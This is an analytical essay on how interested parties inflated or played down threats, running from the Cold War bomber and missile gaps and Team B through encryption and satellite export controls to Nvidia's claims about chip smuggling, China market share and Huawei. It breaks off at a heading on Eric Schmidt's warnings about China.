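In 1955 the Soviet Union showed off its new heavy bomber, the Bison, at an air display in Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the period, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past in different formations and looked like at least twenty. American analysts assumed that many of a fleet's bombers are unfit to fly on any given day, so they concluded that the Soviets could have forty. They then overestimated how fast Soviet factories were making them.

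Supporters of air power had been asking for more bombers for years. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) notes that in January 1948 a presidential commission wanted 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable. After the display, the Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons. In June and July 1956 the CIA's new U-2 spy plane made five flights over the Soviet Union, and its photographs showed that the claim was wrong, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*.

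That title slightly overstates the effect of the CIA's plane, because the forecasts stayed high for more than a year afterwards. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, compared two of them for the White House. In 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. A year later they lowered that forecast to 100 to 200. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of another type, the Bear, in service, so the second forecast was about right and the first was at least double the actual number.

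Photographs could show how many bombers stood on the airfields, but not how many the Soviet leadership meant to build. Analysts assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a large bomber force, when it had decided to concentrate on missiles. Much of this looks like honest error. In March 1956 the agencies warned that they "cannot say with confidence" that their forecast for 1959 would come true. The Air Force may also have been sincere about the Bisons, but its mistake was convenient because it wanted more bombers of its own.

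### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and, six weeks later, the satellite Sputnik. President Eisenhower said publicly that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", and his popularity plummeted. John F. Kennedy then attacked the administration for allowing a "missile gap", which the national security site War on the Rocks calls "a bald fiction". But the intelligence agencies had alarming numbers of their own, so Kennedy didn't have to invent any.

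The Air Force ran the American bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet missile force was a reason to give it more money, which would also benefit the companies that built its weapons. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, lists what each service had forecast in 1960. The table compares those forecasts with the September 1961 estimates in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

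| Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961, as forecast in 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| 1961, as estimated that September | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |
| Mid-1963, as forecast in 1960 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Mid-1963, as forecast in September 1961 | 75–125 | 75–125 | about 250 |

If the September figure of 10 to 25 was right, the Army and Navy estimates had been two to five times too high, the CIA's six to fifteen times and the Air Force's eight to twenty times. The Air Force cut its figure sharply when the new evidence arrived, but it was still the highest.

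The government has blanked out most of the passages about sources in the September estimate. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, credits the Corona spy satellites, which flew several successful missions starting in the summer of 1961, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who was passing secrets to the West. Penkovsky's material had little effect at first because it conflicted with what analysts expected and they were not yet sure they could trust him.

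Even before satellites settled the matter, an official could have seen from the 1960 forecasts that nobody had good evidence. The services' numbers followed their budget interests, and the highest was four times the lowest. The official could also have tested the forecasts by looking for launch sites, since 200 missiles would need far more of them than 50. In April 1960 a small group of intelligence officers, chaired by an Army major, had reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site, its test range at Tyuratam.

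But the official would not have found the right answer by weighing the rival services' forecasts against each other. The true figure was below all three forecasts, and the midpoint between the Air Force's forecast and its rivals' was 125. The Army and Navy had a reason to deny that the Soviet Union had a huge ICBM force, but little reason to suggest that the overall Soviet threat was small, because they needed money to meet it too. The CIA had no missiles to buy, but its forecast was still much closer to the Air Force's than to the Army and Navy's. Gresham, who has written about the satellites for a military history magazine, describes the CIA's early efforts as shots in the dark and adds that the services' opinions often took precedence over them.

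The Soviet government was also an interested party, and it wanted Americans to overestimate its strength. The September estimate noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". American officials who thought Soviet boasts confirmed the Air Force's warnings were relying on two sources that gained from a high missile count.

Accounts of the missile gap can exaggerate too. The Bulletin article relies on Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who wrote that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four ICBMs" when the United States had about forty, a lead of ten to one. The declassified text gives 10 to 25 launchers, which would make the American lead between 1.6 and 4 to one. Ellsberg's figure was not the official estimate, though it may be closer to the actual number of missiles, since the low end of the range allowed for only a few launchers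 at Tyuratam and perhaps one other site.

### Team B and the window of vulnerability

In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet strategy using the same secret evidence its own analysts used. A presidential advisory board had proposed the experiment. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that two generals and Paul Wolfowitz attended, and that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, who had published a warning about Soviet missile strength that January.

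Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were "first and foremost offensively rather than defensively minded", as quoted in *Remembering Team B*, a hostile account from Militarist Monitor. Team B argued that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike. By the late 1970s, many people in Washington assumed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90% of American ICBMs in their underground silos by firing 210 of its own 1,400 ICBMs. They called the period before new American missiles arrived a "window of vulnerability".

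This fear depended on how accurately Soviet missiles could hit a silo. Analysts measure accuracy by *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target in which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance r, a common approximation for the silo's chance of surviving one warhead is

chance of survival = 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Suppose r is 300 metres and the attacker fires two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. About 140 silos survive if the CEP is 250 metres, and about 460 survive if it is 400 metres. A modest error in estimating accuracy can therefore determine whether a country appears nearly disarmed or still has hundreds of missiles, even before counting its submarines and bombers.

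Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the American figures against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet adviser on the defence industry. Before Team B, US intelligence estimated that half the warheads from the first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads would land within about 470 metres of their targets. Afterwards it generally assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet papers give 650 to 700 metres, so the revision made the US estimate less accurate.

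American analysts assumed an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres for the upgraded missiles that the Soviet Union began testing in 1977, while Soviet planners expected 350 to 400. Team B was not solely to blame for this larger error, because the analysts had apparently mistaken the upgrades for a new generation of missiles they expected in the 1980s. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union's ability to destroy American silos in 1991 barely matched what US intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

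The papers are also evidence against Team B's reading of Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union spent heavily on missiles that could survive an attack and strike back, including mobile ones, and abandoned a guided warhead that would have made a first strike more practical. In interviews in the 1990s, retired Soviet officers had denied planning a first strike, but they had reputations to protect. Internal records of test results are better evidence, since nobody wrote them to reassure Americans. Podvig attributes the size of the Soviet programmes mainly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry, but doesn't conclude that they were harmless.

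Some of Team B's reasoning can be seen to be bad even without the Soviet files. According to a 1993 critique in the Los Angeles Times, the panel found no sign of a Soviet anti-submarine system that worked without detectable signals, and took this as evidence that one might exist. Suppose a search would miss such a system 90% of the time if it existed, and would always find nothing if it didn't. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so an official who had thought the system 20% likely should lower that to about 18%. If the system were more secret, finding nothing would lower the probability by less, but it could not raise it.

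Team B's defenders stress its criticisms of method. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of Team B's report, argues that faults Team B criticised, such as rivalry between agencies and the habit of looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, still weaken American assessments of adversaries. That may be true, but a panel that correctly criticises another team's methods can still be wrong about Soviet missiles.

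The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* credited Team B with some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But the committee found that the organisers had set up the exercise so that the panel on Soviet objectives reflected only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to judge which side's estimates were correct.

Team B's members had a less obvious financial stake in the result than the Air Force had in 1960. Team B better illustrates the other problem, where whoever organises a study picks people who already agree with them. There was no third panel to argue that the CIA was already too alarmed, so the competition could push the estimates in only one direction.

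### Threats that Americans underestimated

American forecasts also sometimes underestimated Soviet weapons progress. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, though US intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. An official who dismissed warnings of an early Soviet bomb because weapons laboratories and the Air Force would profit from them would have been wrong by about four years.

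In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that the United States had consistently underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. According to Wikipedia's *Team B*, his charge that the CIA chronically underestimated Soviet strength was one reason for the Team B exercise.

The declassified figures partly support Wohlstetter. In September 1961 the agencies believed that Soviet leaders wanted "several hundred" ICBM launchers over the next few years. They did not forecast beyond mid-1963, but thought that the Soviet Union could then add 100 or possibly even 150 a year. If it had started with 125 launchers, the top of their range for 1963, and added 150 a year, it would have had 1,175 by mid-1970. According to Podvig, it had 1,254 ICBMs in 1970, not counting older types. Analysts who had just been caught overestimating may have become reluctant to predict a large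 force, though that is hard to prove.

The missile gap vanished in 1961, but new evidence in that September's estimate strongly supported one alarming earlier figure. The agencies had credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

### Whether ignoring the alarms would have worked better

The table collects the cases where later evidence allows a fairly clear comparison.

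| What US intelligence expected | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb in about 1953 | 1949 |
| 400–600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers in 1960 | About 200 at most |
| 50–200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 | 10–25 |
| 250–300 medium-range launchers in 1961 | About the same |
| "Several hundred" ICBM launchers some years after 1961 | 1,254 ICBMs by 1970 |
| Upgraded ICBMs with a CEP of 220–280 metres | 350–400 metres |

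These cases are famous ones, so they aren't a sound basis for estimating the rate of false alarms. But they show that dismissing every alarm from an interested party would have failed about as often as it worked. It would have helped with the bombers and the accuracy of the upgraded missiles, but done harm in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was building ICBMs very quickly.

Even for the missile gap, the rule would have helped only a little. An official who crossed out the Air Force's forecast in 1960 would have been left with forecasts of 50 and 150 missiles, which average 100, at least four times the actual number. Most of the error came from ignorance that all the agencies shared, and photographs did far more to correct it than discounting forecasts could have.

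An official who hears an alarm can also pay for better information before deciding. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival is building a dangerous new weapon. A crash programme to match it costs $10 billion, and doing nothing would cost $100 billion if the alarm is true. A year of reconnaissance costs $1 billion and settles the question, but if the alarm is true, starting the programme a year late does a further $15 billion of damage. Building at once costs $10 billion and ignoring the alarm costs $20 billion on average, while looking first costs

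1 + 0.2 × (10 + 15) = $6 billion

Building at once would be the better choice only if the year's delay did more than $35 billion of damage. In this example, the interested party is worth listening to because the alarm, even at 20%, is reason enough to launch the satellite.

According to the Bulletin article, better intelligence could have delayed the American rush to build ICBMs, which left presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. But the Soviet Union had more than a thousand ICBMs by 1970, so the United States would probably have wanted a large force before long anyway. Without the false alarm, the country might have been safer for several years, but it might not have avoided the full expense of the missiles.

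### The missile gap as an analogy for AI

The Bulletin article also compares the missile gap with warnings of an "AI gap" with China. It cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work. The Soviets did much the same with ten aircraft in the Bison display.

Other writers have extended the comparison. War on the Rocks describes a "cottage industry" of defence analysts and think tanks that look for gaps and propose weapons to close them. Its examples, the missile gap and the window of vulnerability, were both false alarms. Including the Soviet atomic test of 1949 would make the list less one-sided. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who thinks the story of a US-China race began as a fiction and that many of its promoters stand to benefit from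 it. Some of them certainly do, but a warning can be accurate and still benefit the people who give it, as an accurate warning about the 1,254 missiles would have benefited the Air Force.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave the Senate a more balanced warning. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), he told senators that exaggerated claims about AI, and confusion about other countries' military progress, were feeding "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". He rejected the idea that the United States had already lost the race to China, because he thought China's military was having similar trouble putting AI to use. He also asked for substantially more military spending on AI. Raising alarm about China would have helped that request, so his refusal to do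 so deserves extra weight. He was still challenging the idea of an AI arms race in a 2025 podcast, according to CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025).

The comparison with missiles is imperfect because AI has many civilian uses and is harder to count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though they accept that the competition could include a race in military AI. A photograph of an empty field could settle an argument about missile launch sites, but no single picture would show whose AI is better. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" and that current ways of measuring what it can do are imprecise.

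But much of the evidence about AI is public. In 1960 an American analyst could not obtain a Soviet missile and test it, but anyone can now download a Chinese open-weight model and test that. People worry about the part that is secret. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out that China also has models that are not publicly available, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government could track Chinese AI by measuring how much electricity data centres use. Like the U-2's pictures of airfields, these measurements would show the size of an effort better than its purpose.

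An unnecessary missile mostly wasted money while it sat in its silo, but a false alarm about AI could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race to build AI more capable than people would make developers neglect safety until nobody could control the result. If they are right, a government that wrongly believed it was behind could create that danger by rushing, even if its rival was not racing. However, the same technology might give whichever country really was ahead a decisive advantage, so missing a true alarm could also be very harmful.

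AI companies also play a larger part in the argument than missile makers did. In 1960 the Army, Navy, Air Force and CIA each had analysts who could study the secret evidence and give the president a competing estimate. AI companies build the models, run many of the tests and tell the government how far behind their rivals are. Shanahan asked for government intelligence agencies to regularly compare American, Chinese and Russian AI, which would give officials a second set of estimates. Although those agencies also gain from alarm, they would not be selling the models.

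## Exporters' claims about export controls, from encryption to AI chips

Exporters who face a ban gain by describing rivals as strong, as the Air Force did when it sought a bigger budget during the Cold War, but exporters want permission to sell. Since the 1990s they have argued that foreign firms can supply whatever the United States refuses to, so controls don't keep technology from an adversary and only cause American companies to lose customers to foreign competitors. The disputes over encryption and satellites are old enough to show how such claims turned out.

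### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. For much of the 1990s the US government generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were about 40 bits or shorter. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 computers. There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys, but in 1998 a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, broke one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

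Software companies argued, largely correctly, that foreigners who wanted strong encryption would get it elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. Network Associates, which sold encryption software, took part in the survey and had a reason to want a high count. But readers could check the products, and a determined buyer needed only one that was good. Software is also easy to copy. In 1997 supporters of the American encryption program PGP legally exported its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild it.

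The industry's claims about money were weaker. In 1995 the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer-company chief executives, warned that the controls could cost American companies as much as $60 billion in sales by 2000. A year later *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a report by a National Research Council committee, estimated that the controls were costing companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year. If the true figure was close to that minimum, losses would have had to grow roughly a hundredfold in four years to reach the executives' figure. Nobody can test their forecast properly, because the government began relaxing the rules in 1996 and ended most of them in January 2000.

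The committee wanted to loosen the controls but keep them. The companies were right that controls could not keep strong encryption from someone who went looking for it. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak export versions probably made many foreign messages easier to read, even while better products were on sale.

### Satellites after 1999

In March 1999 the United States put commercial satellites back on the list of weapons whose export the State Department controls. Congress had ordered this after an investigation into two American companies, Hughes and Loral, which had given China technical help following failed rocket launches. Manufacturers then needed the department's permission even to sell to allies, and complained that customers were turning to European suppliers.

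The American share of commercial satellite manufacturing did fall, from an average of 83% before the change to about 50% after it, according to Ryan Zelnio in *The Space Review* in 2006. Zelnio estimated the lost sales at between $2.5 billion and $6 billion. The range is wide because nobody knows which customers would have bought American satellites under the old rules.

Other things changed at about the same time. The late 1990s had been unusually good for American satellite makers because they built the satellites for two large phone networks, Iridium and Globalstar, which both later went bankrupt. Orders fell after the dot-com crash, and European manufacturers merged into stronger competitors. In a 2007 Commerce Department survey, American space companies blamed the export rules for about $590 million a year in lost foreign sales. But a sales team that loses a contract may find it easier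 to blame licensing than to admit that its price was too high.

The clearest evidence for the manufacturers' claims is a line of satellites that the rules helped to create. A European company, now called Thales Alenia Space, advertised them as free of the American parts that the rules covered, and Chinese rockets launched several. But the satellites did contain some of those parts. In 2013 an American supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports, including parts used in the satellites.

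In 2012 the Defense and State Departments, which did not stand to profit from satellite sales, concluded that most communications satellites could be taken off the weapons list without harming national security. Congress allowed the change but kept the ban on exports to China. The manufacturers' complaint about sales to allies had proved largely right, but it gave little reason to allow sales to China.

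Neither case closely matches AI chips. Foreigners could copy encryption software, and Europe already had satellite manufacturers. China can replace Nvidia's chips only if its factories can make enough good ones, and officials have to establish separately whether they can.

### Nvidia's claim that there was no evidence of diversion

On 17 May 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told Bloomberg News there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Droulers (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*. He said that Nvidia's latest system weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack, and that customers who wanted to keep buying chips monitored themselves carefully. He was then arguing against limits on foreign sales. President Trump had just decided to cancel a Biden-era rule meant to stop diversion through other countries, and Huang welcomed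 the decision.

The newest system's weight had little bearing on whether smugglers were moving older chips. Prosecutors later told a court that a sham property company in Florida had helped send 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Huang may not have known about this in May, because the Justice Department did not announce arrests until November.

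But other evidence was already public. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, listed some of it in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Singapore was already investigating possible diversion, Malaysia's imports of AI chips had risen more than 3,000% in a year, and Chinese engineers had arrived in Malaysia carrying hard drives. The last two are weaker evidence than they sound, because Malaysia was building many data centres, and an engineer who takes data to a chip in Malaysia isn't smuggling the chip. Huang could reasonably have said that there was no proof of diversion, but his claim that there was no evidence was wrong when he made it.

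In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated that China had obtained at least $1 billion of advanced AI processors in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. Nvidia sold about $41 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended that month, so smuggling on that scale would have equalled roughly 2% of those sales. It would not have shown up as lost revenue, because smugglers or their suppliers pay for the chips like other customers.

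Huang's second assurance is harder to defend. He repeated it to Bloomberg on 20 November 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Florida arrests. By then, Nvidia also had its own reason for suspicion. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, in June. Huang later explained that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia's staff to look inside some boxes.

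A blocked inspection is evidence of diversion, though not proof. Suppose Nvidia had thought it 5% likely that a customer was diverting chips. If an honest customer would block an inspection 5% of the time and a diverting one 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a blocked inspection raises the probability of diversion to about 34%. Nvidia seems to have reasoned roughly this way when it stopped the sales, but Huang kept telling the public there was no evidence.

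### What courts have and haven't established about smuggling

In another letter to Nvidia in June 2026, Warren contrasted Huang's assurances with several criminal cases (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In one case, the Justice Department says that Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The case involved exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

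The largest case is still undecided. In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Gerut reports that prosecutors accused him of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. The senators' letters put the value of the servers that reached China, or were meant to, at about $510 million, so anyone citing the case should specify which figure they mean.

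| Claim about smuggling | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hsu's company exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips | Guilty pleas |
| Some computers with Nvidia chips reach China illegally | Huang conceded this to the Senate |
| Smugglers sent 400 chips to China through a Florida front company | Prosecutors' account in a criminal case |
| Liaw ran a $2.5 billion scheme | Charged; Liaw pleaded not guilty |
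| China obtained $1 billion of chips in three months of 2025 | Newspaper estimate |
| Megaspeed diverted chips | Under investigation; Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing |

An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that the company's due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, and that Nvidia gives no service or support to diverted systems. Gerut describes another case in which the accused allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in 2023, but failed because of a company's compliance checks. Court records don't name that company, so it may have been one of Nvidia's partners. We also can't infer from failed attempts how many others succeeded.

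### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

Huang changed his position in front of the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell complete machines to data centres and cloud companies. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said the smuggling happened further down this chain, with "our customers' customers' customer".

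Huang's concession was against Nvidia's interest because it strengthened the case for more controls. But it came after guilty pleas and months of news reports, when another denial could have hurt him more than an admission. It is good evidence that smuggling happens, but not that Huang was now being fully open.

He also made a much narrower claim than in 2025. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. This could be true even if smuggling were widespread, because it concerns what Nvidia believed. When Warren accused him of lying about diversion, he answered that it "was not a lie", because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

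Nvidia's beliefs may not settle whether it broke the law. Under American export rules, a company "knows" about a violation if it is aware of a high probability that one exists, and regulators can infer this awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Commerce Department guidance tells companies to investigate warning signs before a sale. An investigator would therefore want to know what Nvidia saw at Megaspeed, when, and what it shipped in the meantime.

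Huang told the senators that no company alone can stop smuggling. He listed changes at Nvidia, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and Fleet Intelligence, a technology that helps locate its chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported some of these changes just before he testified. They may help, but they also weaken the excuse that the supply chain is too complicated to follow. Congress was considering two bills that would impose further controls, including the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement, which gave Nvidia an obvious reason to offer a voluntary alternative.

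Several sources could still show what Nvidia knew. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted Huang in separate testimony the day before the hearing. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has asked for letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told the company. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee expects Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't come.

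Lutnick's own department is part of the dispute. In the CBS News report *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, insiders said that the department's leaders had obstructed smuggling investigations, and one source said that cases "died inside Commerce". If this allegation is right, the number of prosecutions understates the amount of smuggling.

### Nvidia's claim that its market share in China was zero

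Huang said in 2025 that export controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to zero, and he repeated in an interview on 30 April 2026 that it had "dropped to zero". This was nearly true of Nvidia's own sales. Duprey (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang Said Its China AI Business Was Dead* that Nvidia shipped none of the H20, a chip it had designed for China, in the quarter that ended that month. A year earlier, it had sold $4.6 billion of them in a quarter. Huang's claim was out of date by the autumn, when Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China.

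Zero was badly wrong as a description of which chips Chinese buyers were using. Duprey describes a Reuters investigation that found more than 150 Chinese contracts, procurement notices and other documents for projects built around restricted Nvidia chips. The projects came to more than 23 billion yuan, or about $3.2 billion. Some were only planned, and the total includes buildings and other equipment, so it does not measure chip sales. But Reuters also quoted the research firm IDC's estimate that Nvidia had 34% of AI chip shipments in China in the first half of 2026. That figure includes chips that Nvidia may not have sold directly or legally.

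A share of zero suggests that the controls have let Chinese companies take the whole market, as Huang warned they would, while a share of 34% suggests that they have taken less of it than he implied. The higher figure also suggests that chips are getting around the controls, which weakens the claim that the controls work.

Warren says in the June letter that the smuggling cases undermine the zero claim, and cites Culper Research, an investment firm that alleged that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in its 2026 financial year. Culper had bet that Nvidia's shares would fall, so it had as strong a reason to find hidden Chinese sales as Nvidia had to deny them. Its figure also combines illegal diversion with sales through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and some of those sales may be lawful.

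An official who hears "zero" should ask whether the speaker is counting Nvidia's sales or the chips in Chinese data centres. Nvidia can count its sales from its accounts. To count the chips, it would have to know where its customers' customers sent their machines, and Huang told the senators that this was hard to trace.

### Nvidia's claim that controls build up Huawei

Huang's most important argument is that export controls could strengthen Huawei, and it does not depend on whether the controls leak. Developers choose an AI chip partly for the software that runs on it, and many stay with Nvidia because they have spent years writing programs for its chips. If Chinese developers can't buy those chips, they have to make their programs work on Huawei's, which makes Huawei's chips more useful to the next customer. Huawei can spend the income on better designs, and may eventually sell chips, software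 and models as a package to other countries. This could happen even if Huawei's current chips are much worse than Nvidia's. Huang was still warning in December 2026 that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*.

There is now some evidence that the first step is happening. In December 2026 the Chinese lab DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that the lab had also released the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips. Other companies can now reuse that work, as one would expect if Huang's argument is right.

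DeepSeek's announcement was about running a finished model, which is generally easier to move to a new chip than training one, so it did not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for everything. "Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. A Chinese lab gains politically from showing that it can use Chinese chips, so the published code, which outsiders can test, is better evidence than the statement about traffic.

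The evidence on quantity is less favourable to Huang. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Huang had said in April that China already had the energy and the chips. Epoch's findings support him only on the energy, though one site cannot show how much computing power China has in total.

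If Huawei can't make enough chips, a ban on Nvidia's sales might not help it much yet. Suppose Chinese buyers want 3 million AI chips a year and Huawei can make 1 million, all of which it would sell even if Nvidia were competing. A ban deprives the buyers of 2 million chips without letting Huawei sell any more, though Huawei may be able to charge more. Now suppose Huawei can make 2.5 million chips but could sell only 1.5 million if Nvidia were competing. The same ban would then give Huawei another million sales a year. Huang's claim could therefore be mostly wrong in 2026 and right a few years later. How soon that happens depends heavily on whether China can get or build the machines that make advanced chips, which the United States and its allies also restrict.

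What China would have done without the controls also matters. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 chip in 2019, three years before the controls began, and Beijing restricted imports of the H200 even after Washington allowed them. This suggests that the Chinese government wants a protected market for its own chipmakers whatever the United States does. Huang could reply that Beijing might have been less determined if Washington had never cut off the supply. That can't be tested directly, but Chinese planning documents from before 2022 would show how much of the policy was already in place.

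The satellite case gives Huang some support, because restricted buyers found a European company willing to design around the American rules. But that company could already build as many satellites as its customers wanted. Huawei is closer to having eager customers but too little manufacturing capacity to supply them.

Huang has not said when he expects Huawei to catch up, so nobody can yet score his forecast. A committee could ask him how many AI chips he expects Huawei to make in 2028, and how many he expects it to sell outside China, with and without controls. It could ask Anthropic, which supports the controls, the same questions. Large exports of Huawei chips would be better evidence for Huang's forecast than wider use by Chinese labs, which have few legal alternatives.

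### How Nvidia lobbied

Nvidia made these claims during a well-funded lobbying campaign. In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Teter had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million urging federal lawmakers to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. He also helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group on whose board he had long served. Sources told CBS News that he spoke to government officials several times a day.

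The sum is tiny beside the sales at stake. According to an earlier news report, Nvidia's AI chip sales to China could reach $50 billion in a year. Assuming half of that were profit and Nvidia had paid for the whole effort itself, raising the chance of those sales by 0.04 percentage points would have been enough to justify the expense. A company with this much to gain would lobby hard whether its arguments were good or bad, so the size of the campaign is weak evidence of whether they are true.

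Nvidia got much of what it wanted. In December 2025 lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill*, 2025). The act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. At about the same time, the administration opened the way to H200 sales. The Straits Times reports that Huang confirmed a $25 million donation to President Trump's White House ballroom a couple of months before that decision. The timing raises a fair question about what influenced Trump, but it does not show that the donation bought the decision, because Huang's arguments or the prospect of tariff income may also have persuaded him.

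Nvidia made most of its case where opponents could not answer it. Huang declined to testify at a public hearing on AI on 11 June 2026 but later attended a private dinner with Republican senators, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026). Warren, one of his fiercest critics, had her own reasons to publicise the dinner. But when Huang finally testified in public, he conceded within a morning that smuggling was happening, though he had assured people in 2025 that there was no evidence of it.

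Teter helped direct the Semiconductor Industry Association's lobbying, so an official who hears from both Nvidia and the association that controls strengthen Huawei should not count them as two independent sources.

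## Claims by AI labs and investors about Chinese progress and their own

Huang gave no date for his forecast about Huawei, but AI labs and investors have often included dates or numbers in their claims about Chinese models and their own. Enough time has passed to check some of these claims.

### Eric Schmidt's warnings about China

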